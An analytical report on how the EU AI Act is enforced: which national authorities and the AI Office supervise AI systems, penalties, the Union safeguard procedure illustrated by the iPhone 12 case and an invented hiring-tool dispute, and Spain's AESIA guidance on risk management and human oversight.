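The Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI without ruling on the company's conduct, because by then Ireland's authority had jurisdiction. Questions of jurisdiction will also come up under the AI Act, because most countries that have published a plan divide the supervision of AI systems among several bodies, and the European Commission's AI Office has been the sole supervisor of some systems since August 2026.

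### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A country with several market surveillance authorities must pick one of them as its single point of contact. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to choose these bodies and notify the Commission.

Notifying authorities approve the independent bodies that check AI systems before they reach the market, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026). Once approved, these are called "notified bodies". Such outside checks are the exception. They apply to some biometric systems and to products, such as certain medical devices, that already need one under other EU law, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The provider of a CV-sorting program assesses its own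 product, so a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to read its reasoning on risk and human oversight.

Market surveillance authorities act once a system is on the market. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says they can monitor systems remotely, see a provider's documentation and data sets, request corrections and impose penalties. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and the documentation has proved insufficient. They must accept complaints from anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach.

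The single point of contact handles communication. Germany's deals with the Commission and other countries' contact points, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page. Article 70 does not give a single point of contact the power to correct other authorities in its own country.

Countries must also name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and all 27 have done so. These bodies enforce other laws, but they can obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority.

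Beyond this, governments have a lot of freedom in how they organise supervision. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, points to a recital that lets them follow their own "organisational characteristics and needs". The authorities must work independently and impartially and have adequate resources. But Hungary chose its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority, which is hard to reconcile with independence in any strong sense.

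### Six national designs

**Spain** created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA is attached to the ministry for digital transformation and is the country's single point of contact. According to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, the draft Spanish law would have AESIA enforce most of the bans, the transparency duties, and the rules for high-risk systems in points 1 to 5 of Annex III, which cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. Other bodies would supervise AI in policing, migration and the courts, and AI in regulated products. As of June 2026 the law was still a draft, so AESIA did not yet have its full legal framework.

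**Ireland**, by contrast, gave the work to 15 existing bodies through a statutory instrument in 2025. That September, the government said Ireland was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment was the first single point of contact. The government planned to open a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 to take over that role and coordinate the other bodies. Ireland also has four notifying authorities, two of which are ministers.

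**Italy** passed the first national law implementing the AI Act, which has been in force since 10 October 2025. It makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. The central bank, the financial market supervisor and the insurance supervisor remain responsible for their own sectors. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, did not get the lead role.

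**Germany**'s government adopted a draft law in February 2026 that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, both the main market surveillance authority and the notifying authority. Many other bodies would remain responsible for their own sectors. In June the draft still had to pass both chambers of parliament.

**The Netherlands** published a draft law in April 2026 under which ten sectoral authorities would each do both jobs. Two of them, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate, would share the coordinating role, and the inspectorate would be the single point of contact.

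**Cyprus** has the simplest arrangement. Its Commissioner of Communications is notifying authority, market surveillance authority and single point of contact.

The last column of the table concerns disagreements within a country. In every country the courts can overrule the authority.

| Country | Likely supervisor of a CV-sorting program | Coordinator | Does one body have the last word on what a duty means? |
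|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA | AESIA | Within AESIA's remit, which would cover most Annex III uses |
| Ireland | One of 15 sectoral bodies | Minister, then the National AI Office | No |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | The same agency | Outside finance, mostly |
| Germany (draft) | Federal Network Agency | The same agency | Within its remit, which is wide |
| Netherlands (draft) | One of ten sectoral bodies | Two authorities jointly | No |
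| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | The same commissioner | Yes, or very nearly |

In Ireland, a health regulator and a financial regulator could disagree about what "effectively" means in Article 14, and a coordinating office could bring them together but could not decide the question. Any of the 15 bodies may also publish guidance on the Act. The 2026 amendment only requires an authority to consult other regulators, "as appropriate", when its guidance covers AI systems in areas governed by those regulators' laws.

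This matters less for a single product. A provider of recruitment software in Ireland, for example, will normally deal with the body responsible for employment and won't need to know how the health regulator interprets the same article. Interpretations may differ by sector as well as by country. Bank supervisors in Dublin and Rome have similar training and long experience of working together, so they might interpret Article 9 more similarly than two Irish regulators in different sectors do.

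The authorities' backgrounds vary just as much. Cullen International (2026), a company that tracks regulation, found that nine countries, including Belgium, Sweden and Romania, had given AI enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Luxembourg's draft law gives the main role to its data protection authority. So a telecoms regulator, a cybersecurity agency, a data protection authority and a government minister will all have to decide whether a recruiter can properly oversee an AI system's ranking of job applicants.

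### How many countries have named their authorities

One week before the August 2025 deadline, Pinto found, 21 countries had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. By 17 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute last updated its country table, the position was as follows:

- Nine countries had designated both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
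- Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Spain, Germany, France, Poland and the Netherlands were in this group.
- Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

In March 2026 the Commission's own list showed single points of contact for eight of the 27 countries, and three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were marked as awaiting a national decision. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were missing, although all four had designated their authorities by June and the Danish and Finnish laws were already in force in March. The list therefore reflects how many notifications the Commission has processed and lags behind national law, as Cabas Arráiz (2026) also observes in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*

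Even the figure of nine depends on what counts as designation. Denmark is included because a law in force since August 2025 named three market surveillance authorities. That law apparently covered only the rules that applied at the time, and Denmark still had no supervisor for the transparency duties when they started to apply a year later. The previous government's bill had lapsed with the March election, and the ministry told B.T. that it expected to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year.

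The total may have risen since June, as Poland's lower house passed its bill on 11 June and Germany's was still in parliament. But around a third of member states is a fair estimate for late 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against countries that have not designated an authority. The practical harm is still limited, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

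### Are there really 2,000 authorities?

CMS estimates that around 2,000 market surveillance authorities will interpret and enforce the AI Act, "each one with a possible different interpretation". It adds 208 fundamental rights bodies, for a total of more than 2,200.

The 208 bodies come from the Commission's lists of authorities that already check products under EU law. CMS counts 38 product categories on those lists, including textile labels, crystal glass and tobacco. Since the 2026 amendment, only 11 product laws remain in the part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. CMS's examples of listed bodies include Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. Such bodies could in theory have an AI case if a product in their field contained a high-risk system, but most will probably never open one. The 208 should not be in the total, because they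 enforce other laws.

Cabas Arráiz's database at Ireland's ADAPT research centre lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the 27 plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), of which 41 are market surveillance authorities. Forty-one is too low as a count of everyone who might decide a case, because Ireland's 15 bodies, the ten planned in the Netherlands and the 12 to 14 that a Latvian report proposes would make up nearly all of it. The database also describes the Netherlands as centralised under its data protection authority, which doesn't match the April draft.

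If every country named as many authorities as Ireland, there would be 405 in total. That is a rough upper limit, and the number that regularly apply Articles 9, 14 and 15 is probably well below it, though still several times the number of data protection authorities.

### What the AI Office supervises alone

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems, so fewer bodies can interpret the Act for those systems.

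The larger group contains systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where the same provider or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The other group contains systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The Commission has already designated ChatGPT as such a search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

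National authorities keep four kinds of system even if the provider built them on its own model:

- systems related to regulated products under Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III);
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III).

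The third exception has a drafting problem. Article 74(6) covers financial institutions, while Article 74(8) covers police and border authorities. If the condition is read literally, the police and border exception would never apply. The legislature most likely meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions, but a company or authority could argue otherwise.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) presents the exceptions as general limits on the AI Office's exclusive competence. The amendment applies them only to AI systems built on the provider's own model and makes no exceptions for systems in very large platforms and search engines.

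The AI Office has authority over providers, but over deployers only if they are also the provider or part of its group.

| System or user | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| CV-sorting program that a model developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| Similar program that a start-up builds on the same developer's model | National authority |
| CV-sorting tool inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
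| Surgical software that a model developer builds on its own model | National authority |
| Credit-scoring system that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor |
| An employer that uses any of the three CV-sorting tools and is unconnected to the provider | National authority |

Two programs that do the same job could therefore have different supervisors, depending on who owns the underlying model. If a national authority read "effectively" in Article 14 more strictly than the AI Office, the start-up would have to meet the stricter reading in that country and the model developer would not. Enforcement of Article 14 would also be split, with the AI Office judging whether the provider designed the program for oversight and a national authority judging whether the employer's staff carried it out.

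A provider supervised by the AI Office faces a single interpretation of the Act across the EU. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decisions, so a company could challenge them without going through a national court first. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, which national authorities can use as a model but are not obliged to follow.

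National authorities keep some influence over the Office's cases. An authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to act, and within four months the Office must say whether it will act and, if not, explain why. The Office must also notify the national authority before restricting a system or withdrawing it from that country's market.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The detailed rules on access to case files and time limits were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute submitted its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

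### How many people work on it

Published staff figures cover only part of the AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Uuk cites a New York Times article from September that put the office's AI safety unit at about 40. The two figures probably describe the same unit. The Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030.

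AI Founders overstates the shortage by treating the unit's 36 staff as the control team for the whole EU. The rest of the Office and the national authorities also enforce the Act. But the unit's main expertise is in testing the most advanced models, which is a different job from judging a provider's file on human oversight. Under the amendment's preamble, the Commission is to give the Office enough staff, including permanent staff with technical expertise, but the preamble sets no number and makes this subject to the EU's budget procedures. When the Office finds a breach, it can recover the costs of the case from the company, which helps with money more than with recruitment.

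### National penalties

Article 99 sets maximum fines and leaves the rest of the penalty rules to the member states.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those in Articles 9, 14 and 15 | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaches Article 9 therefore faces a fine of at most €3 million, instead of €15 million under the old rule.

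Below these limits, countries may provide for fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, as long as the penalties are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", as under the GDPR. They decide how far to fine public bodies, and they can leave fines to the courts, as Denmark does under the GDPR. There is no minimum fine. Two countries could both apply the Act correctly and still respond differently to the same first breach of Article 14, one with a warning and the other with a fine of several million euros.

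Countries also set the penalties for duties that Article 99 does not list, such as the duty to support staff's AI literacy. The AI Office can fine companies under its supervision up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any provision that applies to them, including these duties. Member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they write their penalty rules, but the Act does not require the Commission to issue any on calculating fines. Data protection authorities have had a common method for calculating fines since 2023.

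Many countries had not written their rules by the deadline, also 2 August 2025. In April 2026 Cullen International found a national AI law in only three of the 19 countries it surveyed: Denmark, Finland and Italy. Ireland, one of the other 16, had 15 supervisors but no such law.

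## How disagreements between AI Act authorities are settled

A market surveillance authority can restrict an AI system only on its own country's market. If another country's authority thinks the restriction is wrong, the European Commission decides. The AI Act takes this process, called the Union safeguard procedure, from EU product law. It starts only after an authority has restricted a system, and it has no lead authority or vote among regulators.

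### From a national order to a Commission decision

Articles 79 to 81 set out the procedure for settling disagreements, and the 2026 amendment left them unchanged. The *Article 79* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure covers high-risk systems that present a risk, banned systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Authorities can therefore already use it against a banned system, but cannot use it to enforce Articles 9, 14 and 15 until those duties start to apply in December 2027.

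Authorities can hear of a problem in several ways. Zenner, in *The EU AI Act*, an overview of the member states' tasks, lists notices from providers, importers and deployers as well as complaints from the public. The European Commission's *Article 79* and European Commission's *Article 81* pages set out what follows:

1. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights checks it against all the Act's requirements. If fundamental rights are at risk, it also involves the national body that protects them.
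2. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it issues the order. If the breach extends beyond its own country, it tells the Commission and the other member states what it found.
3. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
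4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice.
5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in every member state must restrict the system.
6. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It decides within six months of the notification in step 3, or within 60 days for a banned practice. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the first country must withdraw its measure.

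The Commission's deadline runs from the notification, so if an authority objects on the last day allowed, the Commission has only about three months to decide, or 30 days in a case about a banned practice.

The condition for starting a case is as open to interpretation as the safety duties, so two authorities could disagree about whether to examine a system at all. The AI Act takes its definition of risk from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance. Under that definition, the risk must go beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended purpose or foreseeable use.

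The 15-working-day limit also makes formal disputes more likely. A provider can add a warning to a screen in three weeks, but it probably can't redesign the screen and test it with recruiters. Unless the authority accepts a temporary fix, a case about human oversight could reach step 3 even if the provider wants to cooperate.

When an authority notifies a measure, it must say whether the cause is a banned practice, a breach of the high-risk requirements, a breach of the transparency rules, or a flaw in a harmonised standard (a technical standard; companies that follow it are presumed to comply). The Commission must also start the EU procedure for objecting to a standard if it upholds a measure caused by a flaw in that standard.

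### A hiring tool used in Germany and Spain

Suppose an Irish company sells a CV-sorting program to employers in Germany and Spain. It built this on another company's general-purpose model, so national authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise the program. If the two countries' draft laws pass as written, those authorities will be Germany's Federal Network Agency and Spain's AESIA.

In this invented case, the German agency and Spain's AESIA both examine the program in early 2028 and disagree about what "effectively" means in Article 14. The German agency is satisfied with an override button, but AESIA wants evidence that recruiters notice bad rankings, which the company doesn't have.

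Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator would lead a case like this, but the AI Act gives the Irish authority no special role. It can help the others obtain documents and can object to a measure, but so can the authority of a country where nobody uses the program. AESIA does not need the Irish authority's permission to act in Spain.

The table assumes the shortest permitted hearing and the longest permitted time for every later step.

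| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | AESIA tells the company what it plans to order and why |
| 24 January | AESIA orders the company to correct the program |
| 14 February | The time for correction runs out |
| 15 February | AESIA bans the program in Spain and notifies the Commission and the other countries |
| 15 May | Last day for objections; the German agency objects |
| 15 August | Last day for the Commission's decision |

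The disagreement could end in four ways:

- The company complies with AESIA's order. Article 79 requires it to take appropriate corrective action for every copy it has made available in the EU, so German employers should get the corrected version too. The German agency would have little reason to enforce this, but the company may prefer to maintain a single version.
- Nobody objects to the ban. The German agency must then restrict a program that it considers lawful.
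- The German agency objects and the Commission decides.
- A Spanish court annuls AESIA's ban, and the program returns to the Spanish market.

The German agency has to object if it wants to protect its interpretation, because silence counts as acceptance. This is also true for countries that have not yet named an authority, which have nobody to object or to carry out the restriction.

The Commission decides only whether AESIA's measure is justified, and Article 81 does not let it impose a fine or write its own version of the order. The Commission's reasoning would show how it reads "effectively", but the decision would cover only one program. Article 81 requires the Commission to inform the national authorities of its decision but not to publish it, so a rival company trying to learn what Article 14 requires might have to rely on what the Commission chose to release.

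### How the procedure worked for the iPhone 12

A French case about the iPhone 12 shows how a similar procedure works for radio equipment. On 12 September 2023, France's National Frequency Agency (ANFR) ordered Apple to stop selling the phone in France and to fix or recall those already in use. Euronews reported that the agency had recently checked 141 phones for their specific absorption rate, a measure of how much radio energy the body absorbs. ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12 for non-compliance* (2023) explained that the phone met the limit for the body but exceeded the limit for the limbs.

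France notified the measure on 5 October. Ireland's communications regulator, ComReg, objected on 24 October because it had concluded that the phone met the essential requirements of EU law (European Commission, 2025). Apple's European headquarters is in Ireland, but nothing in the record suggests this influenced ComReg.

Apple fixed the problem in France with a software update on 25 October, long before the EU settled the dispute. ANFR's *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France* (2023) announced that the ban in France would end on 15 December. Meanwhile, the Commission consulted regulators and Apple. Apple told the Commission's expert group on radio equipment that the French tests did not reflect the phone's intended use and could give wrong results, according to the Commission.

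The European Commission found on 19 August 2025 that the French measure was justified, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760*. The decision took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission Implementing Decision on justification of a safeguard measure taken by France*. Apple says in *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* that it disagrees with the findings but has extended its update to every EU country.

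In the iPhone case, the Commission took more than 22 months from the French notification to reach its decision. Under the AI Act's six-month limit, it would have had to decide by 5 April 2024, more than 16 months earlier. The Radio Equipment Directive, which governed the case, sets no such limit, so the AI Act is an improvement on paper. But Article 81 of the AI Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses the deadline. A national ban could then stay in force until the Commission decided, while the same system remained on sale elsewhere.

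People in France got the update about six weeks after the order, while those in other EU countries waited almost two years. A disagreement over Article 14 might take even longer to settle. The French and Irish regulators had a numerical limit of 4 watts per kilogram, but Article 14 only requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system.

One case can't show how long the procedure usually takes. Counting the Commission's decisions would not show how often authorities use it either, because the Commission decides only on measures that someone opposes.

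### Why strict readings spread more easily than lenient ones

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | Yes, in the country of the company's main EU establishment | None; each authority acts on its own market |
| What others can object to | The lead authority's draft decision | A restriction that an authority has already imposed |
| Who may object | The other authorities concerned | Any market surveillance authority, or the Commission |
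| Time to object | 4 weeks | 3 months; 30 days for banned practices |
| Who decides | The EDPB, by a two-thirds majority and later by a simple one | The Commission, without a vote of the authorities |
| Time to decide | 1 month from the complete file, or up to 2½ months | 6 months from the notification; 60 days for banned practices |
| During the dispute | Normally no final decision anywhere | The national restriction stays in force |
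| Can others force a lenient authority to act? | Yes, by objecting to its draft or using the urgent procedure | Only after one of them has restricted the system itself |

In most GDPR disputes, the objecting authorities wanted the lead authority to be stricter. Under the AI Act, an authority objects to another authority's restriction, so the objector will normally be the more lenient one, as ComReg was in the iPhone case. An authority could object that a restriction doesn't go far enough, but the Commission could not make the restriction stricter, whereas the EDPB could tell Ireland to raise a fine.

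In general, a strict authority can trigger an EU-wide decision but a lenient one cannot. If the German agency examines the hiring tool and closes its file, it has taken no measure, so there is nothing to notify or object to. The Commission can't open an Article 81 case just because it thinks Germany's reading is too lenient. It could bring infringement proceedings against Germany before the Court of Justice, but it would be very unlikely to do so over one tool.

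A strict authority does not always trigger a Commission decision. If the company complies with the order, AESIA has no reason to ban the program, and the Commission never considers the question. The same seems to be true if AESIA only fines the company, because the notification duty in Article 79 covers only measures that ban, restrict, withdraw or recall a system. Strict guidance does not trigger the procedure either, because it does not restrict any system. Differences in guidance can therefore last until an authority acts against a particular system.

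A lenient finding can also have some legal effect. Under the general market surveillance law, if one country's authority finds a product non-compliant, authorities elsewhere must presume that it is, unless another authority has reached the opposite conclusion through its own investigation (European Union, 2019). The German agency's favourable report would therefore prevent the presumption from applying at first. But the AI Act's more specific rules and its safeguard procedure take precedence over that law, so the agency would still have to object within three months of AESIA's notification.

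The AI Act protects the public from a lenient regulator better than the GDPR does in one respect. Spain, for example, can protect people on its own market without waiting for Ireland or Germany. Any of the 27 countries can also bring its strict interpretation to the Commission. This gives the strictest authority a lot of influence if it has the staff to build a case and is willing to ban a product. If every authority is lenient or inactive, nothing in Articles 79 to 81 brings the question to the EU level.

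### Systems that a provider classes as not high-risk

A provider can also avoid the safety duties by deciding that they do not apply. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. For example, the Irish company might argue that its program only puts CVs into a common format for recruiters.

The European Commission's *Article 80* page explains how an authority can challenge a provider's classification of its AI system as not high-risk. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, it checks the classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. This leaves authorities less room to develop their own approach to classification than they have when writing their own guidance, where they only have to take the Commission's guidance into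 account "as appropriate".

If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply with the Act by a set deadline. Article 80 does not cap this period at 15 working days, probably because a provider that thought it was exempt may have to do all the compliance work from the beginning. A provider faces a fine for missing the deadline, and also for misclassifying the system to avoid the requirements.

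If the provider does not do enough, the authority follows steps 3 to 5 above. Article 80 doesn't mention the Commission's decision, but Article 81 covers objections to any measure notified in this way, so the same procedure should apply. A lenient classification, like a lenient reading of Article 14, leads to no measure and stays in place until another country acts.

Authorities can use the EU's public database to find systems to check, because providers must register those they consider exempt. Since the 2026 amendment, providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in these entries or list the countries where the system is available. They must still document their assessment and give it to an authority on request, but an authority that wants to know which other countries are affected now has to ask.

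### What the AI Board and other authorities can do

The AI Board has one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. It has far less power than the European Data Protection Board, despite their similar membership. Under Article 66, it can issue recommendations and written opinions, on its own initiative or at the Commission's request, on any question about applying the Act consistently. It also helps authorities share expertise and align their administrative practices, and it can support joint investigations if the authorities concerned agree.

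Marcelin cites researchers who say the Board's tasks are limited to advice and coordination. The Board cannot decide a case, overrule an authority or make its opinions binding. Article 81 doesn't require the Commission to consult it. In the hiring case, the Board could publish an opinion on what "effectively" means, and both AESIA and the German agency could disregard it.

Still, a Board opinion could prevent a dispute if it came early enough. The Board also has a standing group for market surveillance, which serves as the AI Act's "administrative cooperation group". EU product law assigns such groups to develop common methods and compare how authorities evaluate products. If the group agreed on how to test whether recruiters notice bad rankings, the German and Spanish authorities would have less to disagree about.

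The market surveillance law also provides for mutual assistance. If AESIA cannot get the Irish company's test records itself, it can ask the Irish authority, which must supply relevant information within 30 days. The Irish authority can refuse if AESIA has not shown that it needs the records, or if the request would seriously disrupt its own work. AESIA could also use evidence gathered by the German agency without further formalities.

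An authority can also ask another to take enforcement measures. This is less useful in a dispute about the law, because the other authority can refuse a request that it considers contrary to EU product rules. The German agency, which thinks the program complies with Article 14, could probably refuse AESIA's request on that ground.

Joint investigations are more promising because authorities can run them before any authority has taken a position. Under Article 74, the authorities and the Commission can propose one for a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two countries, and the AI Office provides coordination. Ireland, Germany and Spain could, for example, test several recruitment programs using the same method, though each authority would still decide for itself what the results meant.

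Cooperation may become harder as companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay intervention. If the Irish company turned its program into a recruitment agent, AESIA would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model it runs on. A fault in how the agent responds to recruiters could come from the agent itself or the model.

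### When a dispute reaches the Court of Justice

The Irish company could challenge AESIA's ban in a Spanish court, and the judge could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the word "effectively". The Court usually takes more than a year to answer such questions, so the Commission's decision should come first, but the Court's answer would take precedence over it.

If the Commission upheld the ban, the company might also sue the Commission directly in the General Court. The WhatsApp judgment of February 2026 would help the company, but it relied partly on the EDPB having left the Irish authority no discretion. Article 81 lets each member state choose "appropriate" restrictive measures, so the Commission could argue that the company should challenge those measures in the national courts. If Spain lost, it could challenge the decision more easily, since a member state can always ask the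 EU courts to annul a Commission decision.

A rejected applicant in Germany could complain to the German agency about the program. But unlike the GDPR, the AI Act gives people no express right to sue an authority that does not pursue their complaint. The applicant could still sue the employer or the provider under other laws, such as discrimination law. If the outcome depended on whether the program met Article 14, the German judge could refer the question to the Court of Justice even if no authority had acted.

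## What national guidance says about risk, oversight and robustness

Companies have to design their products before the Commission or a court has ruled on what the safety duties mean, so they look to the guidance that national authorities publish. Spain has published the most complete guidance on Articles 9, 14 and 15. Its 16 guides appeared in December 2025 and depart from the Act's wording in several places.

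### How Spain wrote its guides

The guides are linked to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems with an authority's help. Spain adopted the rules for its sandbox in November 2023, before the AI Act was final, and invited applications in December 2024. The government chose 12 high-risk systems from 41 proposals, according to the second guide in the series (AESIA, 2025). *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports 44 applications. One of the chosen systems checks job applications against a job's requirements, much like the CV-sorting program in the earlier examples.

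The companies went through simulated conformity assessments, the checks by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) presents the guides as the result of this work, but AESIA also explains that officials had written earlier versions before the project started. The sandbox therefore tested and refined an existing official reading of the law.

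AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* consists of two introductory guides, thirteen on technical requirements such as data, logging and cybersecurity, and one that explains a set of checklists. It states that the guides are not binding and do not replace the applicable rules, and that they will be updated after the "Digital Omnibus" amendment. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15, so the December 2025 versions of the guides still address the current text.

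The guides are also flexible by design. In the checklist manual, AESIA (2025) says that a system may not need every measure and that a company's own measures can be "equally valid". Companies in the sandbox could submit their own measures, and Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation approved or rejected them. A company outside the sandbox gets no advance approval and has to convince an inspector later.

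### Risk management

Article 9 leaves open who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and by what standard. In guide 5, AESIA (2025) gives that job to the provider and has it use a number:

1. The provider sets its "risk appetite", the highest score it will accept.
2. It lists the system's components, the threats to them and the setting in which people will use the system.
3. It scores each risk by multiplying impact by probability. With five levels of impact and three of probability, the maximum is 15.
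4. It responds to every risk that scores above its appetite.
5. It documents the remaining risk and reviews the whole process regularly.

AESIA's example is a system that helps an employer decide whom to promote. The provider sets its risk appetite at 4. A leak of employees' personal data scores 12, because it is very likely (3) and serious (4). Access controls bring the score down to 4, and the provider may then accept the risk. AESIA describes this score as below the threshold, although the two are equal.

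The method makes a provider's reasoning easier to check, but the result still depends on the provider. AESIA calls risk assessment a "qualitative and subjective exercise". It advises a very low risk appetite for a system that delivers insulin and a much higher one for a film recommender, but sets no ceiling for either. If a critical harm is unlikely and therefore scores 5, a provider with an appetite of 4 has to act on it, but one with an appetite of 5 does not.

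Guide 5 also requires less of providers than Article 9, under which they must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". In the promotion example, the provider may stop once the score is low enough, even if it could be reduced further. AESIA also lets organisations weigh the cost of a measure. This makes the duty manageable, but an authority that read "technically feasible" literally could reject a file that follows guide 5 exactly.

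AESIA suggests that a provider can reduce, accept or avoid a risk, or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. Transferring a risk fits the Act badly. AESIA acknowledges that it suits risks to the organisation, but Article 9 is about risks to people, and an insurance payment to the provider does not protect an employee from discrimination.

On other points Spain's reading is stricter. Article 9 leaves unclear whether the risk measures must cover foreseeable misuse, and AESIA (2025) applies them to misuse in guide 6. For systems that recognise emotions or sort people into categories from biometric data, AESIA expects the risk analysis to justify why the system is needed and why no alternative would intrude less on private life (guide 5, annex). This test resembles the reasoning that courts use for limits on fundamental rights, but it does not appear in Article 9, so another authority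 could require the same justification on a different basis or not require it at all.

### Human oversight

Under Guide 6, effective oversight requires "human presence at some point in the process" and a design that lets people interpret the system's "reasoning mechanisms and results". Article 14(4)(c) requires that the people in charge be able to interpret the system's output, but does not mention its reasoning.

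A recruiter can learn that a score of 80 means a strong match, and see which qualifications raised it, without knowing how the model works inside. But nobody can yet fully trace how a large neural network arrives at a particular answer, so if AESIA applied its second condition strictly, it would exclude many modern systems from high-risk uses.

The measures in the guide suggest a milder reading. To meet the requirement on interpretation, AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, language adapted to the reader, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the result to be different. A provider can offer all of these for a model whose internal workings remain obscure. The wording of Guide 6 therefore goes beyond the law, but its measures mostly explain the law, so a provider can't be sure which an inspector would apply.

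AESIA is clearer on when a person should step in. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who intervenes in every action, from a "human on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. For high-risk systems it "usually" recommends a human in the loop, even when the volume of actions is high. It advises against review after the fact because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. Article 14 does not rank the two approaches, and its requirement that measures be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" could justify either.

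This is a stricter reading of the law, though the guide hedges it and acknowledges in its introduction that human participation in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. A practical objection is that an official who has to confirm hundreds of decisions a day may start confirming them without looking, which is the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to counter.

Spain's guide describes a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces wrong results in a test environment, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot and correct the error. AESIA also recommends that the system record both its own proposal and the person's final decision. The two measures would produce the kind of evidence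 that the Spanish authority demanded in the hypothetical dispute over the hiring tool. However, the forced error mode is optional, and the guide does not specify how many errors staff must catch.

Under Article 14, people must be able to interrupt the system "as appropriate and proportionate". AESIA drops the qualifier and expects every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for continuing the work that depended on it.

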